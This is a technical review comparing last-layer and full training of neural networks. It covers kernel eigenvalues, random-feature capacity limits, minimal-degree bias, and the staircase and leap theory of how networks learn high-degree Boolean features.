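The only evidence that last-layer training is better at simple features comes from constants. A constant doesn't depend on the input, and a network with a bias in its readout can produce one without using its hidden units. Last-layer training had no meaningful advantage on single bits, the simplest features that carry any information.

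### Depth and fractional variance

Yang and Salman also checked whether fractional variance, a degree's share of the kernel's total eigenvalue weight, predicts the loss. They trained ReLU networks with 0 to 10 hidden layers on targets of degree 0 to 3, with ten random starts per setting. Higher fractional variance generally went with lower loss, but the relationship changed with the degree and the training procedure. This makes it hard to compare the procedures by fractional variance, because the same value can go with different losses under last-layer and full training.

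In a similar experiment with 100 random starts, the best depth rose with the degree of the target, as the kernels predict. The results leave out the higher degrees because their losses were high at every depth and varied a lot between runs.

Yang and Salman then trained networks of each depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the best depth was one hidden layer for last-layer training and about five for full training. Extra depth therefore eventually hurts on real images too, but this experiment doesn't test feature complexity. The labels have no known degree and probably mix features of many degrees, so full training working best at a greater depth need not mean that those networks learned more complex features. Depth also changes the number of weights to train and how easy training is. Yang and Salman recognized this problem and did not try to compare simple and complex features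 on images.

### Why full training had to win at higher degrees

With 1,000 frozen units, the readout can only combine 1,000 fixed functions. The 8,128 products of two bits are uncorrelated with one another, so 1,000 functions can account for at most 1,000/8,128, or about 12%, of a product's squared size on average. For products of three bits the limit is 0.3%, so last-layer training could not get its average loss on a degree-3 target below about 0.997, regardless of its kernel.

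In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), the guarantee for learning polynomials requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

The next table compares this limit with the speed of lazy full training. The last column gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error to 37% of its starting value. These numbers come from applying the eigenvalue formula to a very wide ReLU network with two hidden layers and no biases, at half the maximum learning rate.

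| Degree | Number of products | Most that 1,000 frozen units can fit, on average | Steps for lazy full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 100% | about 90 |
| 2 | 8,128 | 12% | about 9,000 |
| 3 | 341,376 | 0.3% | about 1.3 million |
| 4 | 10,668,000 | 0.01% | about 67 million |

In 100,000 steps, lazy full training would learn a degree-2 target almost completely, remove about 14% of the loss at degree 3, and remove almost none at degree 4. For ReLU networks like this one, the theory therefore predicts that full training will clearly beat last-layer training at degree 2 and slightly beat it at degree 3, and that both will fail from degree 4 upwards. If the fully trained networks did learn much of the targets of degree 4 to 6, they probably did so by leaving the lazy regime, in which case the kernels do not explain their success.

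Training only some of a network's units may be enough to overcome the limits of frozen ones. In *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, He, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained a share of the units in each hidden layer and froze the rest. In most of their settings, training a small share closed much of the gap in training error between last-layer and full training. They also derived an error bound for a network with one hidden layer. In one example with five inputs and frozen weights poorly matched to the target, training 4.1% of the units gives 90% of the possible improvement in that bound. They did not separate the error by degree, so it is unclear whether the first few trained units help mainly with complex features.

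### Why erf networks never favoured last-layer training

Last-layer training never did better than full training in the erf networks, even at degrees where the CK has the larger fractional variance. This is probably because the networks saw fresh examples at every step, so the experiment mostly measured learning speed. Both procedures used the same three learning rates, and at equal rates lazy full training learns every product of bits at least as fast as last-layer training does. Fractional variance matters when a network has to generalize from a limited training set, so a larger value should have given last-layer training little advantage here.

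Last-layer training reached a lower minimum loss on constants than whole-network training did. Both should learn a constant quickly, so the difference probably comes from what remains of the random starting function, or from fluctuations during training.

### Did the fully trained networks stay lazy?

The paper does not settle this, since Yang and Salman did not report how far the hidden weights moved. Their learning rates give some reason for doubt.

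A separate experiment measured the highest learning rate at which networks of the same width trained without diverging. For last-layer training, this rate closely matched the theoretical limit, the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. For full training, it was usually above the limit, especially in deeper networks, and a network that trains successfully above the limit is no longer in the lazy regime.

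Under the paper's formula, the learning rate limit for full training of a ReLU network without biases falls from about 1.57 with one hidden layer to 0.47 with three and 0.28 with five. If the listed learning rates are absolute values, the highest rate compared, 0.5, exceeds the limit for networks with three or more hidden layers. With the largest biases tested, even 0.05 exceeds the limit for networks with two or more hidden layers.

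By the same calculation, the learning-rate limit for last-layer training in ReLU networks with biases is 0.40 or lower, so it should diverge at a rate of 0.5. Full training can sometimes avoid diverging by leaving the lazy regime, but last-layer training is a linear regression and has no other regime to enter. Comparing the two procedures at a rate of 0.5 is therefore fair only for the ReLU networks without biases.

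The image experiments used a learning rate of 10, which is above the limit of about 2.8 for full training with five hidden layers and ten outputs, assuming centred images of standard length. The best fully trained image networks were therefore probably not lazy either.

Training a third group of networks, forced to stay lazy, on Yang and Salman's targets would have helped to separate the benefit of the NTK from the benefit of changing features. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) keeps a network in the lazy regime by fixing which inputs turn each ReLU unit on and letting only the weights change. Its experiments compare this version with an ordinary network and random-feature models, all with 512 hidden units.

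### Tracking each degree during training

Each target in these experiments had terms of only one degree, so no single run could show the network learning a simple feature before a complex one. Yang and Salman took 100 measurements per run, which could have shown how long the network took to learn each degree, but they reported only the lowest measurement from each run.

Cao and colleagues followed several degrees within one run and found that a network trained in all its layers learned the lowest degrees first. They also measured the error on new inputs, which showed that the network had learned the low-degree components but overfitted the degree-4 one. A feature can therefore look learned on the training set when the network has only memorized its values there.

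The order can stay the same even when the hidden layers change substantially. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) fully trained networks in the feature-learning regime on images from CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. The targets were Hermite polynomials of the images, so their degrees were known. The networks learned these polynomials in the order that kernel eigenvalues predict.

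However, the differences in speed were much smaller than under a fixed kernel. The time needed to bring the error down to 0.1 scaled as one over the square root of the eigenvalue. If one feature's eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's, a fixed kernel takes 10,000 times as long to learn it, while by this rule a feature-learning network takes only 100 times as long. Feature learning therefore helped most with the features that were slowest under the kernel, without changing which were learned first.

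On these images, the order of learning depends on variance as well as degree. In Karkada and colleagues' approximation, a polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant set by its degree, multiplied by the data's variance along each direction once for every power of that direction. A degree-2 polynomial in directions where the images vary a lot can therefore have a larger eigenvalue, and be learned faster, than a degree-1 polynomial in a direction where they hardly vary.

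*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves a similar ordering for a fully trained network with one hidden layer and standard initial weights, on targets that depend on several perpendicular input directions. The loss falls in steps as the network learns one component after another, from lower to higher Hermite degree. The network needs only polynomially many units and examples, whereas fixed kernels, including the NTK, need superpolynomially many examples for such targets.

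### The same measurement under both procedures

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) gave each network data that a simple function and a complex one fit equally well, and observed which function it learned. They tracked the coefficients of individual products during both last-layer and full training, and averaged the results over ten random starts. They did not measure which feature a network learns first in a mixed target.

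In one experiment the inputs had 15 bits and the target was x0x1, but the training set left out every input in which x0 and x1 were both −1. On the remaining inputs, x0x1 always equals x0 + x1 − 1. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly with the degree-2 product, with the degree-1 alternative, or with any mixture

a x0x1 + (1 − a)(x0 + x1 − 1)

The value of *a* measures how much of the complex solution the network keeps. Last-layer training on 8,192 random ReLU units ended with *a* close to zero. Two fully trained networks, one with four hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer of 65,536 units, kept a noticeable part of x0x1. In the four-layer network, a higher learning rate led to a larger *a*, though it stayed below 0.5 at every rate tested.

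With 40 bits instead of 15, a became smaller under last-layer training but stayed about the same in the fully trained networks. Abbe and colleagues explain why. To represent a product of k bits out of d, the squares of the readout weights must sum to at least about d^k. Gradient descent from zero readout weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest such sum, so each irrelevant bit steers it further from the complex solution. A fully trained network can learn which bits matter, so the irrelevant ones make little difference.

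These results support the claim that last-layer training favours low degrees more strongly, though there are exceptions for both kinds of training. A fully trained transformer, the architecture behind most language models, ended up almost as close to the lowest-degree solution as last-layer training did. When Abbe and colleagues let each position in the transformer use only earlier positions, and removed explicit information about position, the result depended on where the relevant bits were. In a version of the task that fixed one of the two bits at +1, *a* was 0.55 and 0.47 for two of the eight placements tested, and at most 0.15 for the others.

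Last-layer training can also fail to find a lowest-degree solution. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the theory to inputs that are not bits. It proves that last-layer training finds a lowest-degree solution in the "small features regime" and gives an example outside that regime where the training does not find one.

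## Whether frozen layers limit what a network can fit or what it prefers

Yang and Salman found that full training did better than last-layer training on the higher-degree targets. One possible reason is that a thousand frozen random units cannot express a complex feature, however the last layer weights them. Another is that both procedures fit the training examples but learn different functions. A procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

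If frozen layers lack the capacity to fit a function, adding more frozen units solves the problem. If they instead bias training toward the wrong function, widening them won't change that, and only more data or different hidden units will help.

### How many frozen units each degree needs

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculated how capacity grows with width, using degree as the measure of complexity. Their network has one hidden layer of N units and d inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They assumed unlimited data, so the only limit is what each model can express. One model adjusts only the readout. The other keeps the readout fixed and adjusts the hidden weights in the lazy regime. When N is well inside the range from d^ℓ to d^(ℓ+1),

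- last-layer training fits the part of the target up to degree ℓ
- lazy training of the hidden layer fits the part up to degree ℓ + 1

Yang and Salman's experiments use 128 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, so N is between 128 and 128² (16,384). Last-layer training should reach degree 1 and lazy training degree 2. The theorem describes the limit of many inputs, so at this size the boundaries between degrees are not sharp.

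The result rests on the counting argument from the previous section, which compares the number of fixed functions with the number of independent polynomials of each degree. Last-layer training combines N fixed functions, while lazy training of the hidden layer combines N × d, because each unit contributes one function for each of its d incoming weights. The extra factor of d lets lazy training fit polynomials one degree higher.

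This advantage disappears when both models train the same number of weights. A hidden layer of 1,000 units with 128 inputs has 128,000 weights. A frozen layer of 128,000 units gives the readout as many weights, and that model also reaches degree 2. However, it takes about 128 times as much computation to make a prediction, since each unit processes all the inputs.

In simulations with up to 100 inputs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that last-layer training on a degree-2 target did no better than a constant prediction. Lazy training learned that target but failed on a degree-3 target, which was a sum of terms that each depended on a single input. They then replaced the random hidden weights with ones that each pointed along one input axis, and fitted only the readout. The error on the degree-3 target fell well below that of a constant prediction. A frozen layer can therefore support a complex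 feature if its units point in the right directions, but choosing those directions here required knowing the target in advance.

### Matching a single neuron

A single ReLU neuron is very simple in that it depends on only one input direction, but complex in that its polynomial expansion has terms of every even degree. Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem implies that for a neuron without a bias, last-layer training with between d and d² frozen units leaves about 18% of the neuron's squared size unexplained, while lazy training of the hidden layer leaves about 2.3%. A network with one trained unit can represent the neuron exactly, and gradient descent can find the right weights.

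Frozen units can therefore match most of a neuron fairly cheaply, but a very close match is much more expensive. Yehudai and Shamir proved this in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*. Their inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and their target is a ReLU neuron whose list of weights has length d³, with a suitable bias. If a combination of r random features has an average squared error of 1/50 or less, then

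r × (largest coefficient) ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some positive constant c. The random features can be the outputs of a deep random network, so extra frozen layers don't avoid the problem.

The required accuracy is higher than it looks. Doubling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias doubles its output, so the target is equivalent to a neuron with weights of length 1 and an allowed error of 1/(50d⁶). With 10 inputs, that is one fifty-millionth. The theorem also bounds only the product of the number of features and the largest coefficient. It therefore does not rule out using a moderate number of features with enormous coefficients, though Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that this would also fail.

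The proof has four steps:

1. Add up about 6d² ReLU neurons that point in the same direction and have staggered biases. With the right signs, they form a zigzag wave.
2. If the direction is random, the wave has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance. The correlation shrinks exponentially with d.
3. Frozen features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot fit the wave.
4. If they could closely fit each neuron in the wave, they could also fit the wave, by adding up those fits. At least one neuron must therefore be out of reach, and by symmetry this is true whichever direction it points in.

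Making the frozen layer infinitely wide does not remove the need for large coefficients. In *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved that even infinitely wide random-feature models approximate two-layer networks poorly in high dimensions if the overall size of the coefficients is bounded. The features that need large coefficients have small eigenvalues, so last-layer training learns them slowest.

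Training the hidden layers has limits too. E and Wojtowytsch also considered functions whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in input. For some of these functions with 100 inputs, the error of a two-layer network cannot fall faster than about the −0.02 power of the network's norm, a measure of the size of its weights. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the norm by about 2^49.

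### Training only a few hidden units

The previous section mentioned an example from He and colleagues in which training about 4.1% of the hidden units gave 90% of the possible improvement in an error bound. The figure comes from a formula for the effective width of a partly trained layer:

effective width = m × (P + (1 − P)/r)

Here m is the number of hidden units, P is the share that is trained, and r is the number of frozen units that count as one trained unit in the bound. In the example, with five inputs and an initialization scale of 10, r is about 68. With no trained units, the effective width is m/68. Training 4.1% of the units makes it about 3.7 times as large. The bound is inversely proportional to the effective width to the power 7/4, so it drops to about a tenth of its starting value.

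The small percentage depends on a poor choice of frozen weights. At an initialization scale of 1, which gives the best match in this family, r is only about 6.8. By the same formula, getting 90% of the improvement then means training 38% of the units.

The formula also describes an upper bound on the error, not the error of a network trained by gradient descent. In the proof, He and colleagues draw the "trained" units from a distribution that suits a whole class of targets.

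Their experiments with real training gave curves of a similar shape. When they kept the number of trained units fixed and added more frozen ones, the training error fell further, so the frozen units contributed to the fit. In deeper networks, frozen units can also produce new features, because trained units in earlier layers change their inputs. But these experiments measured how well the networks fitted a target, and did not test which function training would produce if several fitted equally well.

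### Does feature learning change the inductive bias?

In a 2021 online discussion, Chris Mingard argued that feature learning reduces the number of parameters a network needs but does not in itself improve its inductive bias. When the hidden layers stay frozen at random values, training the readout alone is enough to fit the target if the layers are extremely wide, but no readout will fit it if the network is only just wide enough to represent the target. On this view, narrow networks have to learn features to fit the data at all, and image classifiers do so because their layers are at least a hundred times narrower than their inputs. Mingard called this a conjecture and wanted a rigorous comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks of finite width.

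A commenter called interstice replied that there are three ways to make the narrow network fit:

- widen it until training the readout is enough
- keep its width and redraw all its weights at random until it happens to fit
- keep its width and train every layer by gradient descent

Interstice saw no reason why a fully trained network and one with frozen layers should have the same inductive bias. Gradient descent might produce a unit that detects cars, which a frozen network would have to approximate with a huge sum of random functions. That sum could match the unit on the training images but fail on new ones. Mingard accepted that width affects the bias somewhat, but expected that a narrow network found by redrawing its weights could also contain a car detector.

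They also disagreed about whether redrawing the weights of an extremely wide network would change its hidden layers. Interstice later found a derivation showing that in the infinite-width limit, requiring the network to fit the data changes only the distribution of the readout weights. Redrawing all the weights in that limit is therefore equivalent to training only the last layer.

Another result from Ghorbani and colleagues suggests that widening the network is not enough. They let the width go to infinity, which removes the capacity limit, and restricted the number of training examples instead. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, regression with either the CK or the NTK learns the target only up to degree ℓ. With 100 inputs, learning x1³ − 3x1 therefore takes about a million examples, however wide the network is.

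The proof reuses the theorem about width. A kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of functions, one for each training example, so the examples play the same role as the random hidden units in that theorem. With too few examples, an infinitely wide frozen network can fit the training data almost perfectly and still predict no better than a constant on new inputs. The limit here is on which fit the network prefers, so extra width can't remove it. The NTK has the same limit as the CK, so full training can do better only by leaving the lazy regime.

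### Sampling random networks

The main evidence for Mingard's view comes from drawing all of a network's weights at random and recording which function the network computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this 100 million times with ten-layer networks on seven input bits. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its string. This measure differs from degree, because the product of all seven bits has the highest possible degree but a very short rule describes it.

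Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that, for ReLU networks, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

A weaker preference would not be enough, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a network has seen 64 of the 128 inputs, 2^64 functions fit its training data, and the vast majority of them are complex and predict the other 64 inputs poorly. In the most strongly biased networks, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so these networks are about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity.

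However, Yang and Salman found random networks without this bias. In the 32-layer erf network described earlier, depth and large initial weights made all the odd-degree eigenvalues equal, so on average the product of all seven bits appears as strongly in random outputs as a single bit does.

Without biases, that network's kernel is zero for any two inputs that are neither identical nor exact opposites. An infinitely wide version would have enough capacity to fit the training examples by training only the last layer, but it would learn nothing about any other inputs except their opposites.

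Mingard and colleagues used the same effect in tanh networks to test whether the initial bias matters for full training. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of either 1 or 8, then trained every layer on 64 of the 128 inputs until the network fitted them perfectly. The networks with larger initial weights had a weaker bias towards simple functions, and they made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. Since both fitted the training data, they differed in which functions they preferred, and full training did not correct this.

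They also used the random samples to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions reproduced the main pattern for three targets and several training set sizes. In a similar experiment, an exact calculation for infinitely wide networks closely matched the trained networks. These results support Mingard's view that the functions random networks tend to compute largely determine which function full training finds.

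But these networks had only seven inputs. The number of examples in Ghorbani and colleagues' result grows as a power of the number of inputs, so a test this small would hardly reveal a difference between fixed and learned features. Mingard and colleagues also limit their argument to why large networks generalize at all. They accept that gradient descent probably enables feature learning, and that this likely helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

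### Which function each procedure chooses on unseen inputs

A more direct test of preference is to use both procedures to train networks on data that a simple function and a complex one fit equally well. In one such experiment, described in the previous section, Abbe and colleagues found that last-layer training replaced x0x1 almost entirely with a degree-1 alternative, while two ordinary fully trained networks kept part of the product. All the networks could have fit either function, so lack of capacity cannot explain the difference.

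Abbe and colleagues identify the lowest-degree fit by first comparing the squared coefficients of each function's highest-degree terms. If those are equal, they compare the next degree down, and so on. Exactly one function that fits the training data ranks lowest.

Take the majority of three bits, and suppose the training data never contains an input with x1 and x2 both equal to −1. The lowest-degree fit is then

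(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3) / 2

This function has degree 2, while majority has degree 3, and they agree on all six training inputs. On the unseen input (−1, −1, 1), majority is −1 but this function gives +1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that last-layer training on random units approaches the lowest-degree fit as the number of inputs grows. Their theorem assumes a very wide layer, readout weights that start at zero, a target that depends on only a few bits, and a suitable activation function. With units that square their weighted sum, terms of degree 1 have no priority over terms of degree 2. With ReLU units, the preference for low degree is weaker because products of an odd number of bits, three or more, need larger readout weights than their degree alone would suggest, so a product of three bits can be as hard to represent as a product of four.

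In the small features regime, the result for real-valued inputs in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* holds no matter which part of the input space is missing from the training data, and it does not require the frozen weights to be Gaussian.

Training the whole network can produce the same preference, even when the hidden weights change substantially. Abbe and colleagues proved this for some linear networks, whose hidden units apply no activation function. Suppose one input bit is always +1 during training. The network can use either that bit or a constant to shift its output. If the initial weights are small, training changes the constant in the readout at normal speed from the start, while the hidden weights barely move at first. The constant therefore supplies the shift before the hidden layer can use the bit. The smaller the initial weights, the less the trained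 network relies on that bit.

Nonlinear networks can also learn low-degree substitutes under full training. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on the product of 15 bits, using only examples in which at most r bits were −1. A polynomial of degree r fits all such examples. As r got smaller, the network learned less of the full product and more of the lower-degree terms. The degree-r polynomial is very inaccurate on other inputs, and for r = 10 its average squared error over all inputs is more than a million.

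In other cases, fully trained networks learned the complex function. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a product of four bits, with one bit fixed at +1, so the product of the other three fitted the training data just as well. When the input contained only those four bits, the transformer almost recovered the full product. Adding a few irrelevant bits made it learn the three-bit product instead.

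### More change does not mean better features

Mingard later co-wrote a paper whose results are hard to reconcile with the idea that feature learning only saves parameters. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared fully trained networks with regression on their own NTKs. One target was a staircase function, in which most of the complex terms build on simpler ones. It took 30-bit inputs and had eight terms, with degrees from 1 to 7. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's.

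Ghorbani and colleagues' result roughly explains why. With 30 inputs, a kernel needs about 900 examples to learn degree 2 and about 27,000 to learn degree 3. Five of the target's eight terms have degree 1 or 2, so a kernel that learned only those would leave 3/8 of the target's squared size as error. With 20,000 examples, one of the fully trained networks reached a test error of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Capacity cannot explain this gap, because the NTK regression could combine about 490,000 functions, far more than it needed to fit 20,000 examples. That count comes from the networks in the main comparison, which had four hidden layers of 400 units. Göring and colleagues did not test last-layer training, but the same limit applies to the CK, so a wider frozen layer should not have done much better.

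The network's advantage over its NTK depends on the target. For polynomials of three hidden input directions, the network also overtook its NTK after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the network and its NTK had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues explain that the functions an NTK learns most easily already suit image classification well but staircase functions badly.

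The amount of change in a network's hidden layers does not reliably show whether it has learned useful features. Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorize because there is no general pattern to learn. Common measures of feature learning often did not distinguish between the two cases.

One measure compares the NTK before and after training. On CIFAR-10, it gave similar results for correct and shuffled labels. On the staircase target, the results began to differ at about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but hardly changed the error on new inputs, so the measure had responded to the output scale and not to the quality of the features.

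Another measure counts how many leading eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel, taken after training, are needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. A low count means the network relies on a few strong features. This measure also failed to separate correct labels from shuffled ones on both CIFAR-10 and the staircase target. A network can organize its last hidden layer around a few features that only encode memorized labels.

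The second measure did closely track the error on new staircase inputs when Göring and colleagues compared the eigenfunctions with the true target instead of the network's own output. But this comparison requires knowing the true target, which is possible for artificial functions but not for most real tasks.

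## How moving hidden layers build complex features from simple ones

On a staircase function, Göring and colleagues' fully trained networks outperformed their own NTKs by orders of magnitude. This is possible because, if the hidden weights can move, learning a simple term in the target can help the network find the variables that the more complex terms use. For targets on random bits, complexity still means degree, but how long full training takes depends much more on how many new variables each term adds than on degree.

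### How each term reveals the next variable

Take the target y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 on d random bits, of which only three matter. Consider one hidden unit with a smooth activation σ and incoming weights w1, ..., wd that all start close to zero, and write s for its weighted sum. While the network's output is still small, gradient descent changes wi at a rate proportional to

average of y × xi × σ′(s)

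For small s, σ′(s) is approximately c1 + c2s + c3s²/2, where c1, c2 and c3 are the first three derivatives of σ at zero. Each part of this sum brings in one variable:

1. The c1 part multiplies the average of y × xi, which is the target's coefficient on xi. That is 1 for x1 and 0 for every other variable, so w1 starts growing at once.
2. Now s contains w1x1, so the c2 part contributes c2w1 times the average of y × x1xi. Because the target contains x1x2, this average is 1 for x2, and w2 starts growing at a rate proportional to w1.
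3. Now s² contains 2w1w2x1x2, so the c3 part contributes c3w1w2 times the average of y × x1x2xi. Because the target contains x1x2x3, this average is 1 for x3, and w3 starts growing too.

Early in training, w1 grows in proportion to time t, w2 to t², and w3 to t⁴. The irrelevant weights receive no consistent gradient at any stage. Once the hidden units respond to the three relevant variables, the readout can combine their outputs into the full target.

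With the product x1x2x3 alone, the averages in the first two steps are zero for every variable. Only the c3 part gives a signal, and it makes w1 grow at a rate proportional to w2w3, so weights that start at zero never move. With the usual random starting values of about 1/√d, the signal is about 1/d. For d = 100 inputs, that is 0.01, while each training example adds a random fluctuation of about 1, so the network must average over roughly d², or 10,000, examples before the signal stands out.

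The target x1 + x1x2x3 is an intermediate case. The weight w1 grows immediately, and then w2 grows at a rate proportional to w1w3 and w3 at a rate proportional to w1w2. Neither w2 nor w3 can grow unless the other is nonzero, but from small random values they grow exponentially. Learning both variables together therefore lengthens training by a factor of only about log d.

### Why a fixed kernel gets no help from the simple terms

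A fixed kernel learns each product independently of the others, and the CK and the NTK each give all products of three bits the same eigenvalue. With 100 bits there are 161,700 such products, and learning x1 and x1x2 doesn't help the kernel find x1x2x3 among them. With d bits, the kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn x1x2x3, whether or not the target also contains x1 and x1x2.

A better choice of fixed features would not help either. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved a lower bound for every linear method whose features are chosen before the relevant variables are known. The bound applies to the error averaged over all possible choices of those variables. For a ten-term staircase hidden among 100 bits, it implies that explaining 80% of the target's squared size takes at least 1.6 million examples and at least 1.6 million features.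 The CK or NTK probably needs far more, since there are about 186 billion products of eight bits.

### Merged staircases and leaps

The same paper identifies which targets a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. The condition, called the merged-staircase property, is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable that no earlier term contains.

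- x1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 meets it.
- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 also meets it, because the linear terms have already revealed all four variables.
- x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3 and x4 arrive together.

In the second example, the degree jumps directly from 1 to 4. The hard part of these problems is finding the relevant variables among d candidates. Once hidden-layer training has found them, computing a function of a few known bits is easy. The proof uses a two-phase procedure that trains the hidden weights first, then freezes them and trains the readout. The second phase is therefore last-layer training on learned features.

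Abbe and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network trained on each example once, when the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves the target x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4 unchanged. Every hidden unit then ends up with w1 = w2 and w3 = w4, so the network cannot distinguish x1x3 from x2x3. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks the symmetry and makes the function learnable.

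For general merged staircases, the theorem uses a polynomial activation of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant variables, so three variables require a degree of about 17 million. For simple staircases like x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, it needs only a smooth activation whose relevant derivatives at zero are nonzero. Neither version covers ReLU, though ReLU networks learn staircases in experiments.

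To cover targets that fail the condition, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined a target's leap. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, with the terms in the order that makes this number as small as possible. A merged staircase has leap 1. They conjectured that a target with leap k takes about

d^max(k−1, 1)

training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The calculation above suggests where the exponent comes from. A product of k new variables gives a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting a signal of that size against fluctuations of size 1 takes about d^(k−1) examples. The power cannot fall below 1 because even a linear function has d unknown coefficients.

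The next table compares this with fixed kernels. Each training step uses one new example, so the last two columns both count examples.

| Target | Degree | Leap | Fixed kernel | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 3 | 1 | d³ | d |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 3 | 2 | d³ | d, times a logarithmic factor |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | d³ | d² |
| x1x2···x6 | 6 | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2···x6 | 6 | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
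| six-term staircase | 6 | 1 | d⁶ | d |

When the target is a single product, full training saves only one factor of d. It saves much more when the target also contains simpler terms. Full training therefore learns complex features here mainly by learning simple ones first, so its advantage on complex features and its simplicity bias have the same source.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric initial weights, trained on random bits or Gaussian inputs, and again excludes a few degenerate targets. The proof covers a narrower case, in which a two-layer network with a smooth activation is trained on Gaussian inputs. The two layers are trained separately, with an extra step that stops the hidden weights from growing too large. For targets with several terms, the proof also assumes that each term contains all the variables of the one before and adds at least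 two.

For Gaussian inputs, repeated variables count towards the leap, so a function that depends on a single input direction can still take a long time to learn. For example, x1³ − 3x1 has leap 3. With 100 inputs, full training should need about 10,000 examples to learn it, while a kernel needs a million.

Each of Yang and Salman's test targets had terms of a single degree k, so its leap was also k, and full training had no simpler terms to build on. Their runs used 100 million training examples, while the leap formula gives about 2 million for degree 4 and 270 million for degree 5. A network that left the lazy regime might therefore have learned the degree-4 targets. This estimate is rough because each target depended on about 35 bits, while the theory assumes only a few.

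### Watching the terms appear during training

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the staircase effect most clearly, before most of this theory was developed. In *The staircase property*, they trained a five-layer ReLU network with 40 units per layer on inputs of 30 random bits. The target was either a ten-term staircase ending in x1x2···x10, or that last product alone. With the same settings, the network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the product.

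They also measured each product's coefficient in the network's output during training. On the staircase, the coefficients rose in order of degree, from x1 up to the product of all ten bits. So the network learned the degree-10 feature, which it could not learn when trained on that feature alone.

In follow-up experiments, Abbe and colleagues rescaled the ten-term staircase to have the same squared size as the single product and trained on a fixed set of 60,000 examples instead of fresh ones. Before rescaling, the staircase had ten times the squared size, which made its gradients larger and could have explained the earlier result. The outcome was the same, and it also held for Gaussian inputs, for bits that were +1 three-quarters of the time, and for a staircase with two branches.

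In the 2022 paper, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned a four-term staircase on 100 bits. Over ten runs, it again learned the terms in order of degree. Simplified equations that track only the relevant variables closely matched the network's error and coefficients throughout training, even though the theory describes the limit of many inputs and units.

The 2023 paper tested targets with larger gaps between terms. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 hidden units on 100 bits, adjusting both layers at once. The target was

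x1 + x1x2···x5 + x1x2···x9 + x1x2···x14

The error fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. The network learned x1 in roughly d steps, the products of five and nine bits in roughly d³ steps each, and the product of 14 bits in roughly d⁴ steps. The length of each plateau depended on how many variables the next term added (the leap), not on its total number of variables (the degree), so going from five variables to nine took about as long as going from one to five. One run can confirm these exponents only roughly, but a fixed kernel would need on the order of d¹⁴ examples to learn the last term.

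### One large step on the hidden weights

The smallest change to last-layer training is to update the hidden weights once, freeze them, and then train the readout as usual. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues analysed this procedure in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), using Gaussian inputs and letting the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion. In that setting, regression with the initial CK or NTK can do no better than the best linear function of the inputs.

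The first gradient step moves almost all the hidden units along a single direction, that of the target's linear part. This matches the first step of the staircase calculation, where only the linear coefficients mattered. Ba and colleagues found that a small step improves the later fit but still cannot beat the best linear function, while a step that grows with the square root of the width can beat it for some targets.

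Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, showed which nonlinear terms benefit. With 256 Gaussian inputs, they compared two targets:

- z1 + z1z2: one large step greatly reduced the error compared with last-layer training on random frozen layers.
- z1 + z2z3: the step did not help.

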